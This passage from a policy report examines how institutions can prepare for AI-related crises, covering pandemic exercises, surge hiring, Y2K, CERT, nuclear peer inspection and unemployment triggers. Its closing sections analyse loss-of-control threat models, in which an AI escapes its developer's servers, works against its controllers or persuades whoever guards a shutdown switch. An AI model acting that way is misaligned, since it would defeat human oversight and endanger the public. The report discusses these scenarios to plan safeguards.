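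The exercise report concluded that the country's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals and social care lacked extra capacity. Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 and asked officials to consider more varied scenarios, keeping non-essential workers at home, and other radical ways to slow a virus. A new board then drew up a work plan that included none of these.

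The ministers' committee never met again. The board, which was supposed to finish its work in 2018, did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, with COVID-19 already spreading, the government had still not fully acted on 14 of the 22 lessons.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. His evidence shows how a committee can make things worse, because a minister who hears that a board is dealing with a problem may stop asking about it.

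Some of the effort was useful. The board had finished a draft emergency law that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which helps explain how Parliament could pass the Act in six days. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that the Brexit planning had left the UK "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that the planning had benefits but found that the government could prepare for one emergency only by stopping work on another. It also thought the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

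Acting on all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus would still have left a large gap in the UK's preparedness. The exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic, so nobody practised stopping a virus early. No UK exercise before COVID-19 tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Only eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus. The body that represents local councils obtained the exercise report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

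The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any civil emergency exercise, the government should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six. The inquiry also wanted experts from outside government to challenge the design of exercises and raise other possibilities before the scenario is fixed.

Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of people, was the first big test of that advice. Its three main days, in September and October 2025, dealt with a new virus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A minister told the House of Lords that the government planned to rehearse recovery in the summer of 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the UK government promised the full report for winter 2026, at least 13 months after the last main day. The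 delay is much shorter if the three-month deadline starts only after the recovery phase. Officials did use early findings in the new strategy, which replaced the 2011 influenza plan. But people who struggled in October 2025 could have used the detailed findings sooner, and a government that splits an exercise into phases can publish a report after each one.

### Specialists on call

A government can't keep hundreds of AI security specialists waiting for an emergency, because their salaries are high and people who leave AI companies soon fall behind. The alternative is surge capacity, the ability to bring in specialists quickly when a crisis hits. In the US, the main obstacle to this is paperwork. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams et al., 2025), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, found that even the faster hiring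 routes routinely take three to six months.

| Obstacle | Effect in a crisis |
|---|---|
| Security clearance | Several months for "Secret"; six months to over a year for the highest levels |
| Citizenship | Many AI experts in the US aren't citizens, so they can't get a clearance |
| Past drug use | It may disqualify people or discourage them from applying |
| Shares in AI companies | Conflict-of-interest rules may require people to sell them for a few weeks' work |
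| Limits of each hiring route | One excludes staff from for-profit companies; another bars outsiders from doing employees' usual work |

If the adaptation buffer is four months and an agency starts hiring an expert the day it learns of a dangerous capability, the capability might still spread before the expert arrives. In the Hugging Face case, the alert of 27 June and the break-in were only two weeks apart.

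The report outlines seven crises that could occur within two to five years. In one, a hostile group uses a frontier model to speed up cyberattacks or make a biological weapon. In another, somebody remotely triggers a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure. An agent might escape its limits and spread across networks, or a military system might misidentify what it detects and start an accidental escalation. These crises call for different specialists, whom the report sorts into eight groups, from people who test models to people who secure hardware.

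The report's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Experts from companies, universities and non-profit organisations would obtain security clearances in advance, train together and leave their jobs for short periods when the government called them up. They would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The report considers four possible homes for the corps, including the White House and NIST. Cheaper steps include listing the experts each agency already has and signing "zero-hour" contracts to keep specialists on retainer.

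A reserve would solve the paperwork problem but might not solve the shortage of people. When attacks surged in October 2026, security firms turned victims away because their staff were busy. AI companies would also need their best people during an AI emergency and, according to the report, would probably resist lending them. Suppose a reserve has 300 people on its list. If 80% have a valid clearance, 70% of those answer within two days, and employers release half of those who answer, 84 report for work. A government that has planned for 300 will discover the shortfall during an emergency unless it has called up the reserve for practice.

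The EU has a cybersecurity reserve of private firms that member states can call on after a major attack. If no attack comes, the firms can spend the time already paid for on preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences. This makes the reserve's budget easier to defend and keeps the responders in practice.

### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem. The work continued for years without a disaster to prompt it, mainly because everyone knew the deadline and nobody could postpone it.

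Progress was also easy to count. Agencies listed their essential systems and reported how many they had fixed. Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman, used the figures to give each department a school-style grade, and newspapers printed the grades. By the government's target date of March 1999, about 92% of essential federal systems were ready, and nearly all were by December.

Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. The US temporarily lost information from some spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. People have argued ever since about whether the spending on repairs prevented worse failures or was unnecessary. In 2005, the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. He thought it would have been cheaper to fix most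 systems after they failed. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected elsewhere.

The comparison suggests that checking every minor system was excessive, but it is weak evidence about banks or power grids, where a failure could have spread before anyone repaired it. Organisations could have left better evidence by recording each fault they found in testing and what it would have done on 1 January. An institution preparing for AI attacks could keep such a log now, so that it can later show what its spending achieved.

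The deadline kept the work going, and the work stopped once it passed. The US government spent about $50 million on a crisis centre for the changeover and closed it within months.

### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It infected an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, so they couldn't receive instructions for removing it. A friend of Morris anonymously posted instructions that night, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was of little use.

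Within weeks, DARPA, which had funded the early internet, set up the first computer emergency response team (CERT), a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University that anyone could call at any hour. In 1990, after separate teams had struggled to work together against another worm, CERT and several others founded an international forum, which now has hundreds of members.

CERT stayed ready because it always had incidents to handle. People reported 132 incidents to it in 1989 and more than 137,000 in 2003, after which it stopped publishing the count because automated attacks had made the number almost meaningless. Staff who handle small incidents every week don't need exercises to remember whom to call, and they always have recent work to show their funders. But a team can become very good at ordinary incidents and still be unready for a different kind.

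### Three Mile Island and INPO

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there had made a similar mistake before recovering, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

By the end of 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its grade. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO put pressure on the owner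 of the Peach Bottom plant, where the regulator had found operators asleep, until its top executives left.

The operators had financial reasons to care about one another's plants. Under US law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, currently up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. In addition to these financial pressures, a government regulator could close a plant.

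US plants became much more reliable over the next two decades, though stricter regulation was part of the reason. Peer inspection also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid, despite regular visits from both INPO and the regulator.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| What kept people working | Does it hold for AI in late 2026? |
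|---|---|
| A date nobody can move (year 2000) | Rarely. The deadlines for post-quantum encryption come closest |
| Progress that outsiders can count (year 2000) | In part. They can count patched systems, but not how safe a model is |
| Frequent smaller incidents (CERT) | Yes, for both cyberattacks and misbehaving agents |
| A small group with similar technology (INPO) | Yes for closed frontier models, no for open-weight ones |
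| A shared bill after an accident (INPO) | No |
| A regulator that can stop the work (INPO) | In part. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but the office that receives reports in California can't |

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) stay ready by handling incidents regularly, and this is the easiest approach to apply to AI. The US government's centre for AI standards already receives voluntary reports. If it had enough staff to handle them every week, it would stay in practice whether or not a catastrophe came.

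Institutions can set their own deadlines. When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, a health ministry could give hospitals four months from that date to finish a short list of defences. Hospitals would take this deadline less seriously than the Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000, because ministers can extend it. Publishing each hospital's progress would make an extension more embarrassing.

INPO would be the hardest to copy. US electricity companies mostly served separate regions and lost little by sharing their methods, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their techniques. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators, which lets outsiders examine its work from within, but those evaluators don't work for companies that would suffer from Anthropic's mistakes. Still, the executives Curi describes seem to expect the public to blame the whole industry for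 one company's accident, which gives them some reason to watch each other.

A law could give developers a stronger reason to want one another inspected by making them share the cost of damage that insurance doesn't cover. Suppose five developers belong to a pool and one of them causes $10 billion of damage, of which insurance covers $1 billion. If the five split the rest equally, each pays $1.8 billion, so the other four would have wanted that company inspected beforehand. Careful companies would object, with some justification, to paying for careless ones, and the pool wouldn't include foreign developers or anyone who had modified an open-weight model. Established members might also use safety grades to keep out new competitors, so a regulator would have to check how members awarded the grades.

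### Measuring readiness

A long plan and a busy committee are poor evidence that an institution is ready. These tests are harder to pass with paperwork alone. The standards are suggestions, except for the publication deadlines, which come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

| Test | Suggested standard |
|---|---|
| Share of exercise findings closed by their deadline | 90%, and every serious one |
| Time from an exercise to publication | Three months for the report, six for the action plan |
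| Time to reach someone who can order a shutdown, by unannounced call at night | 30 minutes |
| Time to restore an essential service from an offline backup | Within its impact tolerance |
| Reservists at work within 48 hours of a practice call-up | The number the plan assumes |
| Time since staff last rehearsed against current AI capabilities | Six months |

More than three and a half years after Exercise Cygnus, the UK had closed eight of the exercise's 22 lessons, or 36%. Publishing that figure every quarter from 2018 would have given ministers a clearer warning than the board did.

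Officials can game a closure rate. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had used jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished work. They can also raise the rate by doing the easy jobs first. A hospital that closes 18 of 20 findings scores 90%, even if the two still open are a backup generator that doesn't start and an intensive care unit that nobody can run without its computers. The hospital should list overdue findings by severity, with a named owner for each. It should count a finding as closed only after an outsider has rerun the failed part of the exercise and seen the staff complete it.

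## How could governments prepare for a sudden loss of jobs?

Economists still disagree about whether AI has begun to put people out of work. A government preparing for sudden job losses therefore has to decide which figures to watch, and what to do when they change, before economists agree on the cause.

### The disputed evidence

The best-known warning comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used ADP payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had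 grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The 19% figure mostly reflects employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Total employment at these companies rose by about 6%, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the pattern, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. In a related analysis, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only nine points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. The pattern also appears beyond ADP's customers. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper based on government employment records, found a 12% fall over ten quarters among workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries and states.

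Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring, since companies may find it harder to train beginners when staff work from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI mostly disappeared. The timing also fits, because the junior share in four countries was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Economists at the New York Fed and two universities roughly estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Moneywise's *NY Fed research finds you're more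 likely to get a remote job*.

However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the 18-point drop shrank only to 15 points. Brynjolfsson's team measured how many young people were employed, while Lambert and Schindler measured young people's share of new hires. Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more exposed to remote work, with a correlation of 0.77, so a modest change of method can shift much of the estimated effect from one to the other.

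A third group of results looks more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey and found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still wasn't significantly higher than in earlier summers. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a study of 21,000 companies in which those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. AI may not have caused that increase, because companies that are already growing can more easily afford it.

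These findings can all be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead adds to the payroll gap but isn't counted as unemployed. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. So far the damage, whatever its cause, has been gradual and has mostly affected people trying to start a career, whereas most emergency support is designed for mass layoffs.

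### Payments that start by themselves

Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that support people's incomes in a downturn without a new political decision. Income tax is one, because people who earn less pay less of it, and unemployment insurance is another. They remove most of the decision stage from the time budget described in the first section.

In the US, most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits programme adds weeks when a state's unemployment, measured in two ways, is high. The total unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job and looking for one. The insured unemployment rate, as the Hawaii Department of Labor defines it, is the number of people eligible for regular benefits divided by the number of workers the insurance covers. States must use one trigger based on the insured rate and may adopt others, which NELP's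 *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015) describes.

In *Direct stimulus payments to individuals* (2019), Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a broader stabiliser under which the government would send money to everyone as soon as unemployment began to climb.

| Scheme | Payments start when | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits, compulsory trigger | The insured rate over 13 weeks is at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 more weeks |
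| Extended Benefits, optional trigger | The insured rate is at least 6%, whatever it was before | 13 more weeks |
| Extended Benefits, optional trigger | The total rate over three months is at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years | 13 more weeks |
| The same trigger, higher tier | The total rate is at least 8%, with the same comparison | 20 more weeks |
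| Sahm's proposal | The three-month average of the national rate is at least 0.5 points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months | One payment per adult and half as much per child, worth 0.7% of GDP in all |

In Sahm's plan, a second payment follows if unemployment rises by at least two points within a year. Once the rate has peaked, the payments shrink according to the formula

share of the full payment = (current rate − starting rate − 2) / (peak rate − starting rate − 2).

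If unemployment started at 5%, peaked at 10% and has fallen to 9%, people get two-thirds of the original amount. Payments stop when the rate is within two percentage points of where it began.

In a test on data from 1970 to 2018, Sahm's trigger would have started payments only during or just after recessions, on average within three months of the start of each. It seems to have given a false alarm in the summer of 2024. The unemployment average crossed the threshold, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, but no recession followed. To allow for political caution, one version of Sahm's plan has Congress agree the details in advance and uses the trigger only to start a vote.

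### What the national triggers miss

Suppose AI eliminates 400,000 jobs in a workforce of 160 million, and everyone affected looks for another job. The unemployment rate rises by 0.25 percentage points, half of what Sahm's trigger requires. If all of those people belonged to an age group with 10 million workers, that group's rate would rise by four points and the payments still wouldn't start. If 100,000 of them gave up looking, the national rate would rise by only about 0.19 points.

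A larger shock would reach the threshold, but with a delay. If a million jobs disappeared in one month, the unemployment rate would jump by about 0.6 percentage points, but its three-month average would not rise by half a point until the third month. The figures for that month would come out early in the fourth.

Slow job losses could fail to activate the trigger. If unemployment rose by 0.03 percentage points a month, it would never be more than 0.36 points above its low of the past year, even after rising 1.8 points over five years.

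Extended Benefits have a similar weakness, because they require unemployment to be higher than in earlier years. Suppose a state's total unemployment rate rises from 5% to 7% and stays there. For about two years, 7% is well above the required 110% of an earlier rate. After that, officials are comparing 7% with 7%, and the extra weeks of benefits end even though unemployment hasn't fallen. In 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years to avoid this. A 1994 study, *Extended Benefit Triggers*, had already found that these comparisons greatly affect how many people get help.

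The insured rate can also fall while unemployment stays high, because it excludes people who have used up their regular benefits. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) for early December put Arizona's insured rate at 4.78%, just under the threshold, so the state's Extended Benefits ended on 12 December. Two weeks later, the department listed Arizona's total unemployment rate at 7.4%, which would have kept the benefits going if the state had adopted the optional trigger.

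Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a collapse in hiring of young people could leave the insured unemployment rate almost unchanged.

### Watching one age group or occupation

A trigger based on one group's unemployment rate would catch job losses that don't show up in the national rate, but it would also cause more false alarms. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 young graduates each summer, and their true unemployment rate stays at 7%. The survey would still show a rise of half a percentage point or more from one summer to the next about a third of the time, purely by chance. Raising the threshold to two points would cut these false alarms to about 4% of the time, but the trigger would then miss half of all genuine two-point rises.

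Real figures are about as unsteady. Average summer unemployment among recent graduates has ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. That range is three times Sahm's threshold. Fairlie and Wu also found that the rate is nearly two points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so a trigger has to compare each month with the same month in earlier years.

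Payroll records cover many more people, which reduces the noise, but the result depends on choices that a lawyer could dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have put the shortfall for July 2025 at 13% with one method and 15% with another. A law that released money at 14% would have paid out under the second method but not the first. Job titles were also missing for about 30% of the sample, and the team filled in what it could from each worker's other records.

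A general slowdown can look like an AI shock too. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. A trigger could filter out such a slowdown by comparing occupations exposed to AI with others, but it still couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

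The cause of unemployment may not matter much when governments decide whether to help. An unemployed graduate needs an income whether or not AI is the reason they can't find work. The cause matters more when governments decide how long the help should last, because jobs lost in an economic slowdown tend to return.

### The claims surge of 2020

A good trigger achieves little if the office that pays the money can't handle the number of claims. In the week to 14 March 2020, fewer than 300,000 Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits. About 3 million did so the next week and more than 6 million the week after. The highest weekly figure before the pandemic was 695,000, in 1982.

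When unemployment claims surged in spring 2020, state websites crashed and phone lines jammed. Several states ran their benefits on decades-old software, and New Jersey's governor asked for volunteers who knew the programming language COBOL. Congress had wanted to replace each person's lost wages, but many state systems couldn't calculate that, so it added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. As a result, most eligible workers could receive more than they had earned at work.

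Congress also created a new programme for self-employed people and others whom the insurance didn't cover. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 38 days after the law passed to make their first payments under the programme. To save time, states at first accepted applicants' own word that they had lost work, and criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits. A May 2026 letter from the Department of Labor cites an official estimate that unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic totalled $100 billion to $135 billion. In the same letter, more than six years after the surge, the department was still offering states money to finish work left over from the 2020 programmes.

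Although the programme was chaotic, it succeeded in getting money to tens of millions of people during the worst job losses since the Depression. The federal tax service handled its one-off payments better. In 2008 it had needed 60 days to program its computers for such payments, according to Sahm. In 2020 the first payments arrived about two weeks after the law passed, probably in part because the service had done this before.

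In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to prevent fraud, widen access and speed up payment of unemployment benefits. OpenOMB's *State Unemployment Insurance and Employment Service Operations* shows that two years later Congress took back $1 billion that officials had not yet committed. A state can test whether its system could handle a surge by running ten times its normal number of claims, including some fraudulent ones, through a copy of the software.

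### Short-time work in Germany

Germany tries to prevent job losses through its short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*. An employer with too little work cuts people's hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces 60% of the net pay they lose, or 67% if they have children. In 2009 the economy shrank by more than 5%, yet unemployment barely rose. Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn of the OECD estimated that the scheme had saved more than 200,000 jobs by late that year. Other measures also helped, such as letting staff take time off in exchange for overtime they had already worked. In April 2020, about 6 million people were on short-time work.

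A 2016 study by Almut Balleer and colleagues, *Does short-time work save jobs?*, separated the permanent rules of a short-time work scheme from the changes politicians made during a crisis. The permanent rules saved jobs at low cost, while the crisis changes seemed to have no effect. This is a good reason to settle the terms beforehand, since employers are more likely to keep their staff if they already know that help will come.

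Short-time work subsidies suit temporary shocks because they help a company keep trained people it will need again. If an AI system permanently takes over a fifth of the work in an accounts office, the subsidy pays staff to wait for work that isn't coming back. They would probably do better to start looking for other jobs early, before hundreds of others with the same skills do. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's version kept many people employed, but also kept workers in unproductive companies when a shock persisted. German law normally requires employers to show that the loss of work is temporary. Germany has a separate allowance for permanent losses, which pays people for up to a year while they retrain and look for another job.

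Neither version helps a graduate whom nobody has hired.

### Support for jobs that don't come back

Sahm's payments would be an expensive way to help a small group. If US GDP is $30 trillion, one round costs $210 billion. In the example with 400,000 lost jobs, that is $525,000 per lost job, though each adult would receive only about $700. Giving those 400,000 people another 26 weeks of benefits at $500 a week would cost $5.2 billion. Sahm designed her payments to revive spending in a recession, and an economy in which AI is replacing workers while output grows may not need a boost to spending.

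Wage insurance is aimed more directly at people who lose a career. From 2002, a US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade gave those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to a cap. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the extra taxes they paid covered the programme's cost. The result may not hold if many industries lose jobs at once, because wage insurance works only if people can find other jobs. The programme also required officials to certify that trade had caused the layoffs. Proving that AI had caused layoffs would be harder, so eligibility should probably depend on losing a job in a listed occupation, for whatever reason.

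Governments can subsidise employers to hire young people who can't get a first job. In 2020 the UK's Kickstart scheme began paying six months' wages for 16-to-24-year-olds on benefits. About 163,000 young people started jobs through the scheme, compared with the 250,000 planned, and auditors couldn't tell how many of those jobs would have existed without it. By the time the scheme was running at full size, employers were short of staff.

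Efforts to monitor job losses from AI have moved faster than plans to support the people affected. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI every month, but it is a research product, and no support payments depend on it. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report how many workers they laid off and how many jobs they left unfilled because of AI. The number of unfilled jobs would be more useful, given how the payroll gap arose. However, companies may not answer frankly. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first months.

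A government could link the existing measures to support in stages. The thresholds here are only an illustration.

| Signpost | Prepared action |
|---|---|
| The payroll gap for a group widens for six months | Open a small hiring subsidy and update the list of occupations |
| The group's unemployment is also two points higher than in the same months a year earlier | Start wage insurance and longer benefits for that group |
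| National unemployment meets Sahm's trigger | Extend benefits for everyone, without comparing with earlier years, and vote on general payments |

The first stage is inexpensive enough that frequent false alarms are acceptable. The second requires two different kinds of data to agree. The third is so expensive that it seems worth waiting for a vote.

None of these stages provides a way to pay for permanent support. Sahm compares her scheme to a rainy-day fund, which the government fills in good years and spends in bad ones. US unemployment insurance works in much the same way, using taxes on employers' payrolls, and more than 20 states had to borrow from the federal government after claims surged in 2020. Those states could expect to repay the loans from payroll taxes once payrolls recovered. If AI permanently reduced paid employment, claims would rise while payroll tax revenue fell, and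 the government would need to tax something else, such as profits or consumption.

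## Which harms cannot be left to adaptation?

A government that misjudges a wave of job losses can raise benefits the following year. Most adaptation likewise happens after something goes wrong, when people repair the damage and change their procedures before it happens again. Four conditions can make this approach inadequate.

- **The harm is irreversible.** Nobody can bring back the dead or make stolen medical records secret again.
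- **It outruns any response.** The damage is complete before even a well-prepared institution can notice it, decide and act.
- **Attack stays cheaper than defence.** New kinds of attack often have an advantage at first. The problem is an advantage that remains after defenders have had years to catch up.
- **It disables the institutions meant to respond.** A court can't review an order from a ruler who has dismissed the judges.

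Institutions can sometimes adapt to a harm that is only fast or only irreversible. NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes, too fast for anyone to stop it, but the company recovered because it could rebuild what it had lost. If a harm is both fast and irreversible, remedies come too late, and institutions can only avoid it or defend against it. These measures have to work the first time, and lowering the odds may not be enough. A catastrophe with a 1% chance each year has about an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, and halving the annual chance still leaves nearly 10%.

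### Five harms compared

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Harm | Irreversible? | Outruns any response? | Attack lastingly cheaper? | Disables responders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Rarely | No | Not so far | No |
| Cyberattack | In part | Sometimes | Unclear | Only in a long, wide outage |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Yes | Possibly | Probably, for a new contagious disease | In the worst cases |
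| Loss of control over AI | In the worst cases | Possibly | Unknown | In the worst cases |
| Concentration of power | Often for decades | Usually not | Doesn't apply | Yes |

Fraud is the harm best suited to adaptation, because most of the damage is financial. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues, and the firm kept operating. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, and they must usually refund people tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000. Some victims still lose their savings, but society can keep improving its defences while the fraud continues.

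Institutions can handle most cyberattacks by adapting. In the autumn of 2026, many attacks failed, and those that succeeded mainly exploited weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. Defenders also have a lasting advantage in software, because once someone writes a fix, copying it costs almost nothing. Adaptation works less well for stolen secrets, which nobody can recover, and for attacks that cut off power and communications for weeks.

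Defence against disease is much more expensive, since every person needs a vaccine dose. It is also slow. Governments and vaccine developers have set a target of 100 days for producing a vaccine against a new disease, compared with 326 days for the first COVID-19 vaccine. If cases doubled every week, an outbreak would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so other measures would have to slow it until a vaccine was ready.

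An attacker still has to make the pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that governments can intervene at the steps where groups like this fail. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

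That is a good reason to start now, but it doesn't show that such measures are enough. Screening stops only people who order from a company that screens. If AI increased the number of groups able to make a serious attempt from 10 to 1,000, the share of attempts that get past the defences would have to fall to a hundredth, for example from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, to keep the risk the same. For this harm, it seems reasonable to restrict the most dangerous AI help as well as the materials.

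Concentration of power is usually slower, so people may have time to respond, but the institutions they would use to respond are the target. In March 1933 the German parliament passed a law that let Hitler's government legislate without it, and no German institution could then lawfully reverse the change. Rulers have also depended on people who might disobey. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs. Legislators therefore have to decide who may command military or police AI systems, and who can refuse an order, before those systems replace many soldiers and officials.

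### When nobody can regain control

Some losses of control would be much easier to manage than others. Gruetzemacher begins with the definition in the International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A government needs a plan for containing the systems and recovering if regaining control is still possible, but only preparation beforehand can help if it is not. An irreversible loss of control could mean extinction, or it could mean a permanent future in which people no longer make the important decisions.

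Gruetzemacher divides the extremely harmful cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to control it. For example, it might have just escaped its developer's computers and still depend on a few servers, so responders would have a short time to act. In an accidental case, agents might interact too quickly for anyone to supervise them, much as trading programs do in a sudden market crash, even though no system intends to escape.

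His accidental cases also include "slow capture", in which society relies on AI for so long that people lose the skills and authority to manage without it. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, but slow capture has no sudden event to trigger them. Once people depend on the systems, switching them off might do more harm than leaving them on. Regularly working without AI seems a better protection.

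In this account, resilience is meant to make recovery possible, even if extremely difficult, where it would otherwise be impossible. Experts would list the conditions that recovery depends on and protect each one. For example, power stations would keep a physical shutdown control that no hacker could bypass, and robots would stop working unless a facility under human control regularly renewed their permission. These protections would rely on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence can't overcome, so planners would not need to outwit a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

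This is a promising way to choose safeguards, but nobody has tested it. The list would have to be complete, since a single missing item could leave a way round all the others. A system might also persuade the person guarding the switch. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that many measures may have little effect unless most of the world adopts them, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. Planners also have to guess what would be "impossible" for a system more capable than any that exists.

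### The case for resilience over restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should put resilience first and reject what they call nonproliferation. Nonproliferation policies limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences to build models or bans on open-weight releases.

Kapoor and Narayanan think limits on the spread of AI capabilities would not hold. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and costs keep falling, so a government would have to become increasingly intrusive to enforce its rules. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. They expect restrictions to delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most.

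They also think that relying on restrictions makes failure worse. If somebody steals or leaks a model's parameters, a society that has neglected its other defences has no protection left. When many products use the same few models, one flaw affects all of them. Restrictions also leave fewer independent researchers able to study the models closely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They call catastrophic misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, a speculative risk, because the true risk may be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements settled the question. Estimates of the AI risk are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. As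 a warning, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software. The government investigated a programmer for releasing such software but later dropped most of the controls, and the same technology now protects online banking.

These are serious objections to a permanent system of control, but even a few months' delay can help a lot. In the time budget at the start, the unprepared institution finished 90 days after the capability had spread. Delaying that spread by three months would have let the institution finish in time, provided it started on time. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They say that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well.

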